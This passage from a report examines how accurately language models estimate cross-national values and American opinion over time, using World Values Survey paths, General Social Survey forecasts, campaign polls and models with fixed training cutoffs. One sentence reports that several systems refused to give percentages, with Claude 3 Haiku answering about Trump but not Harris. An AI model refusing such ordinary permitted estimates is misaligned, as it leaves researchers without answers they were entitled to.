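Naming the country removed 61 to 71% of the error. When no country was named, the models' answers were closest to the ones they gave for places such as Uruguay, Argentina, the United States and Taiwan.

The error varies widely between countries. Averaged over the four models, it ranges from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results are in East and Southeast Asia. Most of these countries have languages with plenty of text on the web, so a shortage of training data is not an obvious explanation. Japan has the third-largest error. Gemini's error there is 0.255 and Claude's is 0.466, which is more than the average country's distance from the centre of the map.

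A model can also place a country near the right point on the map with several wrong answers, because the errors can cancel out. On average, the models put the acceptance of abortion at 4.14 out of 10, against 3.23 among the survey's respondents. They also estimated that 35% of people would name independence as an important quality in children, against 50% in the survey. The first error makes a country look more secular, and the second makes it look more traditional by almost the same amount. The model and survey averages do not cover exactly the same mix of countries and years, so the gaps are approximate.

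A model can also estimate a country's position well without having learned recent data. Some countries, such as the Netherlands and Uruguay, moved only about 0.13 units per decade. For them, repeating a ten-year-old survey would give an error of at most about 0.13, which is smaller than the average error of any of the four models.

It may be possible to estimate a country's position on the map without surveying it. In their 2005 article, Inglehart and Welzel estimated the positions of 64 countries in the 1999–2001 surveys, 12 of which had never taken part before. Their formula used income per person, the share of workers in industry or services, years under communist rule and a constant for the country's cultural zone, which they calculated from earlier waves. For the average country, the estimated and real positions fitted within a circle covering less than 2% of the map. On a map that extends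 0.7 in each direction, that circle would be about 0.22 wide. The comparison is rough because the two maps use different weights, but it suggests that the formula's error is in the same range as the models'.

### The nearest wave

Daryani and colleagues estimated how many years a model's answers lag behind a country's latest survey. They took the model's answers to the prompt that names only the country, found the survey wave with the nearest point on the map, and counted the years from that wave to the latest one. If a model's point for Argentina is closest to the 2006 survey and the latest survey is from 2017, the lag is 11 years. They left out Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, which had moved too little on the map for the comparison to be very informative.

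| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lag in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 95% interval | 2.6 to 6.6 | 4.9 to 9.3 | 4.0 to 8.1 | 2.6 to 7.0 |
| Median lag in years | 0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Countries nearest their latest wave, out of 36 | 20 | 13 | 15 | 21 |

This result is compatible with the finding by Liu and colleagues that models fit the latest wave best. When Daryani and colleagues averaged the distances over all countries, every model was also closest to the latest wave. Claude was only slightly closer to it, with an average distance of 0.180 from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before. The average lag arises because an older wave was closer for many individual countries.

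The lag can take only a few values because each model's estimate is matched to the survey with the closest result. India's last two surveys date from 2012 and 2023. A model whose estimate is slightly closer to the 2012 result gets a lag of 11 years, even if the estimate is almost halfway between the two results.

### How random error produces a lag

A more serious problem is that the nearest wave can be older than the latest survey but never newer. An error that places a country too far back counts as a lag, while an equal error in the other direction counts as zero, so a model that is up to date on average will still appear to be behind.

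The following example is an additional analysis with invented numbers and does not come from the paper. A country is surveyed in 2000, 2006, 2012 and 2018, and it moves 0.1 units along a straight line each time, from 0.0 to 0.3. A model's estimate is correct for 2018 on average, but it has a random error that is equally likely to take any of five values:

| Error | Model's position | Nearest wave | Measured lag |
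|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 2006 | 12 years |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 2012 | 6 years |
| 0 | 0.3 | 2018 | 0 years |
| +0.1 | 0.4 | 2018 | 0 years |
| +0.2 | 0.5 | 2018 | 0 years |

The average lag is 3.6 years, although the model does not tend to be out of date. If the measure allowed a model to be ahead of the latest survey, the last two rows would count as −6 and −12 years and the average would be zero.

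The errors in this example are about as large as the real models' errors, and the result is similar to those for Gemini and Qwen. The latest wave is nearest in 60% of cases, compared with 56% and 58% for those two models. Random error could therefore account for most of their lag, though this does not prove that the lag is an illusion. All four 95% intervals exclude zero, which does not rule this out, because an average of numbers that are never negative will be above zero almost regardless of what the model has learned.

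Claude's result is harder to explain this way. If countries moved in straight lines and errors were equally likely in both directions, the latest wave should be nearest at least half the time. For Claude it was nearest in 13 of 36 countries, and a share that low would come up by chance about one time in fifteen. Many of the real paths also bend, which makes an error more likely to put Claude's answer nearest an older wave. The result is some evidence of a real lag, but not strong evidence.

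The direction of the errors suggests a cause other than the models being out of date. Most of the 40 countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that was merely out of date would place them too low on both axes. Claude, Gemini and GPT did place countries slightly too low on the secular axis, by about 0.05. On the self-expression axis, Gemini showed no bias, but Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too high, by 0.04 to 0.12. These three models either overestimated how far people had moved towards self-expression or have a bias in that direction unrelated to time.

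A better measure would extend each country's path beyond the latest survey, so that a model's estimate could fall ahead of that survey. Researchers could also add random errors of a realistic size to the true latest positions, calculate the lag these errors produce, and subtract it from the lag they found.

### The years since the latest survey

Even a perfect measure of this kind would show only how far a model lags behind the latest survey. Most of those surveys took place between 2017 and 2020, and the most recent is India's, from 2023. The documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025, more than eight years after the latest American survey in the study. The test cannot show whether the model has learned of any changes in American values between those dates.

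Adding those eight years to the measured lag would be wrong. A model that had learned exactly what Americans thought in 2025 would still get a lag of zero or more, because there is no 2025 survey to compare it with. The test would also count every change in opinion since 2017 as an error of position. If opinion had moved back towards where it was in 2011, the model might be closest to the 2011 survey and appear six years out of date.

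The eighth wave should be complete by the end of 2028, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022). That project paid for 4,000 interviews in South Africa in late 2024. Repeating the test with the new data and the four models' archived answers would show whether their apparent errors were partly changes that happened after the seventh wave.

### Naming the year of the latest survey

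If a model's default picture of a country is out of date, telling it the right year might correct it. The researchers compared each model's distance from the latest survey with and without the year in the prompt. The improvement ranged from −0.005 for Claude to +0.009 for GPT, and none was reliably above zero. A test on the median found a gain of 0.016 for GPT, but the researchers ran that test on four models without correcting for multiple comparisons. The gain is also less than a tenth of GPT's remaining error.

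Daryani and colleagues conclude that including a date in the prompt does not correct a model's lag. They also point out that a large effect was unlikely, since a prompt without a year and one that names 2018 refer to roughly the same period. If much of the error is unrelated to time, as the biases above suggest, no date could remove that part.

Adding the latest date to the prompt did not make the models' estimates for that period more accurate, but a date can still shift a model's estimates from one period to another. In the tests of movement, the estimates changed substantially when the year in the prompt changed from around 2000 to around 2018.

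### How far the models move a country

To test change, the researchers used the prompts that name both country and year, and joined each model's points for a country into a path. The first measure compares net displacement, the straight-line distance between the first and last points. If a country moved 0.40 units in the surveys and 0.20 along the model's path, the ratio is 0.5.

This ratio means little for a country that went forward and then back, because its net displacement is close to zero. So the researchers first sorted the countries by the shape of their paths. Four had moved less than 0.13 units per decade in total, and the researchers left them out of the lag analysis. For the rest, they calculated straightness, which is net displacement divided by the total length of the path, and is 1 for a country that never turns. A country that moves 0.20 units forward and 0.15 back has a straightness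 of 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14.

Because each survey is a sample, the researchers drew new samples from its respondents 2,000 times and recalculated the path each time. They called a path directional only if the whole interval for its straightness was above 0.7, and a candidate reversal only if the whole interval was below 0.5. Ten countries had directional paths, including Germany, Brazil, Turkey and Thailand, and six had confirmed reversals. The researchers could not classify the paths of another 20 countries from the data, including the United States and China.

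On the ten directional paths, every model moved the countries too little:

| Median ratio of modelled to observed movement | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten directional countries | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| All 36 countries that moved | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

All four intervals for the directional countries lie entirely below 1, so this result is much more certain than the lag. A researcher who used Claude's simulated answers in place of survey respondents to study a change in values would find less than half of that change in a typical country from this group.

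The modelled direction of change was usually right. The angle between the modelled and observed movement was under 90° in 83 to 92% of the 36 countries, but under 45° in only 50 to 69%. This is less impressive because most countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that moved every country that way would also get most directions right.

In the four countries where values barely moved, the models showed too much change. The median movement in the surveys was 0.097 units, and the models produced between 0.113 and 0.170. The researchers say that four countries are too few for a statistical test. But one would expect too much movement in stable countries and too little in fast-changing ones from a model that has learned a typical amount of change and applies roughly that amount everywhere. Such a model would miss the growing distance between countries, which *Worldwide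 divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found to be greatest between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

### When the changes happened

A shuffling test checks whether a model reproduces a particular country's history or only the general trend. Suppose a country first becomes more secular and then, between its second and third surveys, moves towards self-expression. A model that reproduces both steps in that order agrees perfectly with the surveys. If the researchers swap its two steps, each is at a right angle to the real one and the agreement falls to zero. A model that moves the country diagonally both times agrees moderately with each real step, and swapping its steps makes no difference because it contains no information about the order of the changes.

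Daryani and colleagues measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between each modelled step and the real one, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They averaged it over a country's steps and subtracted the average for the shuffled order. The remainder is the timing signal:

| Timing signal | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
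|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 countries that moved | 0.123* | 0.085* | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| 14 countries with four surveys | 0.204* | 0.158* | 0.101* | 0.028 |
| 27 countries with all components | 0.096* | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.020 |

An asterisk marks values whose 95% interval excludes zero. Only Gemini passes in every version. Its average agreement was 0.404 in the right order and 0.281 after shuffling, so even for Gemini, most of the agreement comes from the general direction of change. Qwen moved the directional countries farther than any other model did, but it showed no sign of having learned when those countries changed.

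The row for countries with four surveys is more informative than the row for countries with three, because three surveys give only two steps and therefore a single swap. But the four-survey row has the fewest countries. GPT's signal is distinguishable from zero only in that row, so it would be premature to say that the model has learned nothing about timing.

The test also gives little evidence of whether a model has learned when a country changed quickly, because a cosine does not depend on the length of a step. If a country moved in one constant direction, quickly before 2010 and slowly afterwards, shuffling would not change the result, even for a model that had learned both speeds exactly. Countries with straight paths can therefore add almost nothing to the signal, which shows whether a model has learned when a country changed direction.

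### Reversals in six countries

The clearest changes of direction were in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, which each turned back sharply at one of their surveys. The researchers measured each turn as the angle between the steps before and after it, so 0° means that a country continued in the same direction and 180° means that it went directly back. The six turns were between 129° and 169°. To check that these did not depend on the choice of questions, the researchers recalculated each path with a different index of the same values. Vietnam had seemed to reverse too, but its path on the other index was nearly straight, so they reclassified it as ambiguous.

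A model reproduced a reversal if it turned at least 120° at the same survey and its steps before and after the turn were together at least half as long as the real ones. The second condition is needed because two tiny steps can form a sharp angle by chance. Across the 24 combinations of four models and six countries, the models turned sharply in seven and met both conditions in four: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan.

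Japan, where the turn was on the self-expression axis, shows how loosely the different measures are connected:

| Japan | Turn | Length of the two steps | Distance from the latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 129° | 0.24 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 173° | 0.19 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.5 | 138° | 0.15 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 169° | 0.11 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 38° | 0.11 | 0.347 |

Claude reproduced more of the shift in Japan's values than any other model but placed the country farthest from its actual position. Gemini came closest to the latest survey but failed the second condition. A test of current accuracy alone would have ranked Gemini above Claude instead.

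Half of the successes come from Japan, which only just qualifies as a reversal. The upper limit for its straightness was between 0.490 and 0.498, below the cut-off of 0.5. Japan moved 0.147 units per decade, above the minimum of 0.13. The researchers also tried a minimum of 0.16, and with that Japan would have counted as stable. Without Japan, the models reproduced 2 of 20 reversals.

India was a borderline case under the rule for success. Claude turned it by 162° but covered 48% of the distance, and the rule requires half. Zimbabwe was a clear failure. Its surveys from 2001, 2012 and 2020 show the largest movement of the six, 0.49 units around a turn of 146°. Claude turned it by 150° at the right survey but moved it only 0.09 units. The other three models covered no more than a quarter of the distance and continued in roughly the old direction.

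Even the seven sharp turns could be due to chance. If every step pointed in a random direction, we would expect a third of all turns, or eight of the 24, to be 120° or more. This is only a rough comparison, because the models' steps are not random and most follow the general trend. A better comparison would be how often the models turn sharply at surveys where the country did not. Without it, the four successes are weak evidence that any of these models has learned about a reversal. The next section describes a more recent reversal, in American attitudes, that models also missed.

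### Limits of two axes and a single instruction

One of the main limits Daryani and colleagues name is that two axes leave out most of what people mean by culture, such as customs, identities and institutions, and the results may not hold for political opinions or attitudes between groups. Another is that the surveys were irregularly spaced. A country that became more secular after one wave and less secular before the next would appear unchanged, and a model that had learned about both changes would get no credit for it.

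The third limit is that a model may not use everything it has learned. A training corpus contains a lot of writing about how Zimbabwe or Japan changed, and a model may have stored some of it without using it to estimate percentages for a given year. The researchers tried only one prompt, which simply stated the country and the year. A prompt that first asked the model to recall the country's recent history, or that supplied the results of an earlier wave, might produce more accurate paths. If it did, the weakness would be in retrieving what the model has already learned, and better prompts could correct it without new training data.

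## Forecasting American attitudes after the training cutoff

Daryani and colleagues asked models about surveys whose results were already public, so a model could do well by reproducing results from its training data. Predicting a survey that nobody has carried out yet is harder, but if a model could do it, developers might make up for old training data by estimating how far opinion has moved since. Few studies have tried this, and most of their data come from the United States. In the most direct test, a model failed to predict a large fall in acceptance of same-sex relations, most of which appears to be real.

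### How a temporal holdout works and how it leaks

In a temporal holdout, a tester picks a date, gives the model survey results only from before it, asks the model to predict a later result, and compares the forecast with what the survey found. Statisticians test forecasting formulas the same way, but a formula uses only the numbers supplied to it, whereas a language model also draws on its training text, which may contain the later result.

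Suppose a tester shows a model survey results up to 2010 and asks about 2018. A model trained in 2021 may have learned the 2018 figure from a news story or a research paper. Even without the exact figure, an article about growing support for legal marijuana would reveal the direction of change. Telling the model to imagine that the year is 2010 does not remove this knowledge.

Survey results can also leak into a model's training data if its real cutoff is later than the one its developer states. The stated date usually describes the pretraining text, but post-training can add newer examples, and a company may update a model without changing its name. The safest test uses results that first appeared after the company finished the model, because they cannot have been in the training data, although earlier surveys on the same topic may still have hinted at them.

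### Sixteen questions from 2010 to 2024

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, a single-author preprint, used General Social Survey questions on topics such as marijuana, abortion, gun permits, social trust and government spending. For each question, Ghenis calculated the percentage of respondents who gave the more liberal answer. In the largest test, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received results up to 2010 and predicted those for 2024. These are six of the 16 questions:

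| Answer | 2010 | 2024 | Forecast for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 68% | 60% |
| Government spends too little on health | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 25% | 31% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 40% | 30% |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 60% | 46% |
| Government spends too little on race issues | 34% | 51% | 37% |

Across all 16 questions, the model's forecasts were wrong by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Assuming that nothing would change after 2010 gives an average error of 9.2 points. The questions on marijuana and health spending account for almost half of the model's improvement over that assumption. On the typical question where answers changed, the model predicted only about a quarter of the change.

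Ghenis reports that the model got the direction right on 15 of the 16 questions (94%), but the preprint's results table shows two wrong, which makes 14 (88%). One of the two is the share of Americans who call themselves liberal, which was 29% in both years, so there was no direction to predict. Of the other 15 questions, the model got 14 right, only one more than if it had predicted that every answer would become more liberal.

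The preprint's introduction gives a larger advantage of 2.2 times over three statistical methods. These are a straight line through the past results; exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level and slope with more weight on recent waves; and ARIMA, which here predicts the next change from the last one. The 1.44 in the conclusion is the more meaningful figure. It refers to the assumption of no change, and the results section gives errors only for that assumption, so readers cannot check the larger number. If both numbers described the same test, the statistical methods would have been wrong by about 14 points on average. This is possible, because a trend extended for 14 years can overshoot badly, but the three methods would then have done worse than predicting no change.

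The model could also have seen some of the answers in training, because the results of the 2012 to 2018 waves were public by its stated cutoff of September 2021. Ghenis acknowledges this risk, but there is little sign that the model benefited. In 2018, 50% already supported abortion for any reason and 56% wanted more spending on race issues. A model drawing on those figures would be unlikely to predict 46% and 37% for 2024.

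These were also the two largest errors, at 14 points each. Part of them may come from the survey's partial switch to web questionnaires, which nobody forecasting from 2010 could have foreseen. NORC classifies the question about spending on race issues as likely to be sensitive to survey method, and has not ruled out the same sensitivity for abortion.

The 2024 figures also changed slightly in March 2026, a month after the preprint. NORC's *Release Notes for GSS 1972-2024 Release 3a* (2026) list corrections to the data for five of the 16 questions, including those on marijuana and social trust. NORC had assigned some respondents to the wrong version of these questions in the 2022 and 2024 data. The average error of 6.4 points may therefore need a small revision.

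### A fall that GPT-4o did not predict

Ghenis ran a cleaner test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the question on same-sex relations, which is not among the 16. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and NORC collected the 2024 answers between April and December 2024, according to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025). The preprint gives late 2024 as the publication date of the results, but NORC first released them in May 2025. The later date strengthens the test, because no version of GPT-4o that OpenAI finished before that release can have learned the result, whatever its real cutoff.

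Respondents to the survey say whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. The prompt described GPT-4o as a social scientist in 2021 and listed the share of Americans who had chosen "not wrong at all": 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was 54.7%.

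Only the first forecast in this table comes from the preprint. The others are simple calculations from the six figures in the prompt.

| Method | Forecast for 2024 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 points |
| Line through the last two figures | 67% | 12 points |
| Last value | 62% | 7 points |
| Line through all six figures | 61% | 6 points |

GPT-4o did worse than all three. It predicted a rise of 7 points in three years, which is faster than the rise between any two consecutive figures it had received. The line through all six figures came closest partly by luck, since acceptance had grown faster in recent decades and the line was already too low by 2021. One question is not enough to rank forecasting methods, but GPT-4o both missed a turning point and overestimated how fast the old trend would continue.

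The prompt left out the 2022 wave, in which the share was 61%, although by Ghenis's dates NORC released that wave five months before GPT-4o's cutoff. It also left out a sharp drop that Gallup measured on a similar question in May 2023. GPT-4o may have learned about both, but the prompt placed it in 2021. The experiment therefore tested how the model extends a list of numbers, not what it would have predicted from everything it had learned by October 2023.

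The model was also overconfident. In its other forecast in this test, on marijuana, it predicted 73% with a range of 70 to 76%, and the result was 68.5%. For a wider set of 17 questions, Ghenis asked GPT-4o for ranges that should contain the 2024 result 80% of the time, but they contained it 59% of the time. The preprint widens such ranges to correct for this. Its forecast for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2030 is 66%, with a widened range of 57 to 75%, and the 2024 result is already below that range.

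GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is several generations old. Current models might have made more cautious forecasts, but the same test won't work on them because the 2024 results have been public since May 2025. Testing a current model fairly requires a survey wave that NORC has not yet published.

### How much of the fall is real

The simplest explanation to check is chance. The General Social Survey's *homosex* page lists how many people gave each answer up to 2022. In 2021, 1,621 of 2,611 people chose "not wrong at all" (62.1%), and in 2022 it was 1,377 of 2,249 (61.2%). If NORC put the question to about the same proportion of its sample in 2024 as in 2022, there were roughly 2,100 valid answers that year. For simple random samples, the standard error of the change from 2021 to 2024 is then

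√(0.621 × 0.379 / 2,611 + 0.547 × 0.453 / 2,100) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

The next table shows how many standard errors the fall amounts to, including the usual range of design effects for the survey:

| Period | Fall | Design effect 1.0 | Design effect 1.5 | Design effect 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024 | 7.4 points | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 6.5 points | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

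All six values are far above the threshold of 1.96. Ghenis noticed the fall after looking at 17 questions, which makes an extreme result somewhat more likely, but even the smallest value in the table remains significant after a correction for 17 comparisons. By contrast, an earlier dip in the series, from 33% in 2002 to 31% in 2004, was well within sampling error.

A change in survey method does not seem to explain the fall in acceptance after 2021. Ghenis describes the 2021 wave as a mixture of web, telephone and in-person interviews and the later waves as mainly web-based, and suggests that people may be more candid on the web. But the 2021 wave was remote-only, and the survey brought back in-person interviews afterwards. In 2022, 44% of respondents answered in person, according to Wells and colleagues. If the web made people more willing to admit disapproval, acceptance should have been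 lowest in 2021, but it peaked that year.

The 2022 and 2024 results are even easier to compare, because NORC repeated the 2022 design in 2024. According to the General Social Survey's *modesequence* page, 43% of respondents in 2022 and 46% in 2024 were in the group that received an interviewer's visit first. A difference that small cannot explain a fall of more than 6 points, particularly on a question that NORC considers less likely to be affected by survey method.

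The make-up of the sample is a more serious concern. Surveys normally give some respondents more weight than others to correct for over- or underrepresented groups. The preprint's description of its calculations includes no weights, and its percentages for 2018, 2021 and 2022 match the raw counts exactly. That matters because Wells and colleagues found that people who answered an initial web invitation in 2022 were more often college-educated than those who first received an interviewer's visit. Acceptance of same-sex relations also varies with income, from 43% in the lowest-income quarter of the 2024 sample to 67% in the highest.

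The results by party suggest that the sample's party mix changed. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance fell by 7 points among Republicans, 5 among Democrats and 2 among independents. If the three groups had been equal and constant in size, the national figure would have fallen by about 5 points, not 7. The rest of the drop probably comes from the sample having relatively more Republicans or fewer Democrats. Some Americans may have changed their allegiance, but NORC also lists party identification among the questions likely to be sensitive to survey method. Acceptance also fell by 7 to 10 points in each of four age groups, with a 10-point fall among people under 30, so generational replacement cannot be the cause.

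Gallup provides an independent check. It interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone in May 2026, as Fox 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reported, and asks whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The figures below come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) and, for marriage up to 2025, from the results that Gallup (2025) published the year before:

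| Share of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 71% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 71% | 71% | 69% | 68% | 65% |

Gallup's 7-point fall between 2022 and 2023 is about 3.3 standard errors for simple random samples of 1,000. It is close in size to the fall in the General Social Survey, and NORC's switch to web questionnaires cannot have caused Gallup's fall. The two surveys differ on who changed. In Gallup's data, acceptance among Republicans fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2026, to 35%, while acceptance among Democrats barely changed.

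The evidence indicates a real reversal of several points, although the exact figure of 7 is less certain. Ghenis leans towards treating it as a short-term fluctuation in a polarised election year and argues that forecasts of values should concentrate on the long trend. The 48-year rise is still far larger than the fall, but Gallup's figures have stayed down for four years in a row, through 2026, which is long for a temporary effect of the 2024 campaign. For a developer who wants a model to match current opinion, even a temporary fall matters if it lasts longer than the model is in use.

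### Predicting opinion without past results

Few people who ask a chatbot what Americans think will give it earlier survey results, so the model usually has to rely on what it learned in training. That takes a different ability from extending a series of results. A model could be good at continuing trends but give outdated estimates of current opinion when it has no surveys to work from, or the reverse.

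*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) tested models without showing them past results, on a subject where opinion moves much faster than on moral questions. It used answers that other researchers had collected from about a dozen models almost every day during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Each model had to predict the percentage of voters who would say in an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five polls from July to October.

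All nine models in the Harris comparison overestimated her favourability. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Restricting the comparison to the days around each poll did not remove the error. Some models gave the same answer for days in a row.

The models' predictions for Trump were closer to the polls and to one another, but the polls were unreliable. Two polls conducted on the same days in August must have differed by well over ten points, since the models' predictions were typically 5 to 8 points below one and as much as 10 to 15 points above the other. One poll covered likely voters and the other covered all adults. Because the polls differed this much, moderate errors on Trump are weak evidence against the models.

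The errors on Harris are too large to explain that way, and old training data don't explain them well either. Harris became more popular after she entered the race in July 2024, so a model trained on older data should have placed her too low. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little about her as a candidate, which could explain large errors but not why every model erred in the same direction. Other possible causes are training text that overrepresents certain media or online communities, and post-training that favours answers developers consider acceptable.

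Models with web search changed their predictions more often, but they were not consistently more accurate. The study does not establish whether they failed to find recent polls or found them and gave them too little weight. Asking each model the same question with and without the latest polls in the prompt could separate these explanations. If the polls corrected the prediction, the model lacked current information. Otherwise, more recent data would be of little use until the model learned to rely on them.

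The models also predicted the answers of people who would vote, while the benchmark polls measured opinion weeks or months earlier and often included people who would not vote. This may explain a few points of the difference, but hardly 30. Several systems also refused to give percentages. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, answered about Trump but not about Harris. The comparison therefore covers the models most willing to predict, and these may not be the best informed.

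GPT-4o overestimated both Harris's popularity and the acceptance of same-sex relations, but in the test with 16 questions, an older OpenAI model underestimated the share of liberal answers by 4.4 points on average. This result is evidence against a general rule that models overestimate how liberal Americans are.

### Whether larger models forecast better

These failures might soon disappear if forecasting improved quickly with model size. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of size using Americans' Changing Lives, a panel survey that has followed the same people through six waves from 1986 to 2019. Each model received a person's answers from the earlier waves and predicted that person's answer to a question in 2019.

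Ziems and colleagues began with 85 small models that shared the same basic design and training text but differed by up to a hundredfold in the computing power they used. More computing power steadily reduced the error and accounted for 88% of the differences between models. They then tested 35 larger base models with openly available weights. The best, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of the answers correctly. They estimate that another 5 points would require more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would never exceed 77% if the trend continued. Predictions of how groups answer the World Values Survey improved much faster with scale.

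These estimates extrapolate far beyond the range of the experiment, and the researchers advise treating them as rough magnitudes. They also apply only to pretraining. The study did not include models that reason step by step before answering or search for information, as the leading commercial models now do. The training text of most of the 35 models extends past 2019. It is unlikely to contain individual participants' answers, but it describes the events of the years before the last wave, so the experiment is not a strict temporal holdout.

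A model's accuracy on individuals also doesn't show how well it predicts national change. Suppose 620 of 1,000 people accept same-sex relations in one wave, and 70 of them change their minds by the next, but no one else does. A model that predicts everyone will repeat their last answer is correct for 930 people but misses the entire national fall of 7 percentage points. Another model might be wrong about 350 people, half of them in each direction, and still predict the national figure exactly. An accuracy of 65%, or even 77%, therefore doesn't show whether a larger model would have predicted the fall in 2024.

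## Models trained only on text from before a fixed date

A tester who finds a lag in a commercial model can rarely identify the cause, because the training text spans many years and post-training adds other people's judgments. Training a model only on text from before a known date removes much of this uncertainty. In the General Social Survey, 48% of Americans supported legal marijuana in 2010 and 68% did in 2024. Suppose a developer trains a model only on text written through 2010 and asks it what share of Americans support legalization. If it answers 48%, it matches 2010 opinion, and its 20-point error against the 2024 survey comes from the age of its data. If it answers 35%, either text from earlier decades has lowered its estimate or the people who wrote its training text supported legalization less than the public did. If it answers 58%, the writers may have supported legalization more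 than the public did, or the training data may include text written after 2010.

This reasoning requires polls from both dates and a model trained on no text from after its cutoff. Researchers have built models with fixed cutoff dates and tested whether later text leaked in, but they have hardly begun to compare these models with polls.

### Attitudes to COVID-19 in text from 2019

In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) tested whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose training text ended in October 2019, could predict how Americans would divide over COVID-19 about a year later. They used the original version, which was not trained on human feedback, so judgments people made after that date could not shape its answers.

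The researchers began every prompt by introducing a speaker, either a strong conservative who had voted for Donald Trump or a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton. They then wrote that a pandemic had become one of the biggest political issues, named a disputed measure, such as compulsory face masks, and stopped mid-sentence after words such as "I believe this is a" for GPT-3 to continue. They covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and ran each wording 500 times for each speaker, for 179,000 completions in total.

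Another OpenAI model converted each completion into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers used these numbers to calculate whether the completion was closer to "good idea" or "bad idea", or to one of a similar pair of phrases, and compared the results for the two speakers. They counted a forecast as correct if the speakers differed in the same direction as Democrats and Republicans did in surveys from 2020. GPT-3's forecasts were correct in 84% of cases. It gave the right direction for 35 of 37 questions on older issues, such as abortion and gun control, which its training text covered.

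GPT-3 got some answers wrong. Its conservative speaker was more in favour than its liberal speaker of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, and more likely to call the virus dangerous. When the researchers had GPT-3 justify its answers, liberal speakers who did not fear the virus often cited their trust in government and science, while conservatives who did fear it often described it as a foreign weapon. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such misses may show where events departed from what earlier debate implied. They may also be model errors. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody surveyed Americans in 2019 about a hypothetical pandemic.

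GPT-3 did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, according to the researchers' statistical tests. A simple rule that liberals favour public protection and conservatives favour personal choice would also get most of the issues right. But that rule was less obvious beforehand than it seems now, because psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

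A more serious problem is that people who had lived through the pandemic wrote the prompts with hindsight. The earliest surveys on the virus found little difference between the parties. By telling GPT-3 that masks and vaccines were political controversies, the researchers revealed part of the outcome. The experiment therefore tested whether GPT-3 could predict which side each party would take once they disagreed, but not whether it could predict that they would disagree.

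### Why a party gap is easier to predict than a level of support

A model can get the direction of a gap between parties right even when its estimates are very poor. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans support a mask rule, and a model estimates 50% and 45%. The direction is correct, although the estimate for Democrats is 35 points too low and the estimated gap is 5 points instead of 30. A model that underestimates support in both parties by 20 points still gets the size of the gap exactly right, because equal errors cancel out.

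The direction also depends on attitudes that change slowly. In 2019, Americans already differed by party in how much they trusted institutions and how they weighed freedom against safety. The total share of Americans who would accept a lockdown depended on the number of deaths, the cost of closing businesses and what political leaders said. No text from 2019 contained that information.

The scores in *In Silico Sociology* measure similarity to a phrase, and its speakers are committed partisans rather than average voters, so the paper does not estimate the level of support. GPT-3's answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. They were almost always near the middle when the prompt asked for a "stance" but more partisan when it asked for an "opinion".

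When measuring a lag, the level of acceptance matters more than the direction of the difference between parties. Acceptance of same-sex relations fell after 2021, but Democrats remained the more accepting party, so a model that missed the fall would still have scored perfectly on a test of direction alone.

A missing year of training text also makes little difference when simulating votes. *Out of One, Many* (2022) compared votes simulated by GPT-3 with those of real people in three presidential elections. Among conservatives and weak partisans, the simulated votes matched the real ones more closely in 2020, after the training text had ended, than in 2012 or 2016. Most people vote for the same party from one election to the next, so older text is still useful for predicting their votes.

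### Talkie and its modern influences

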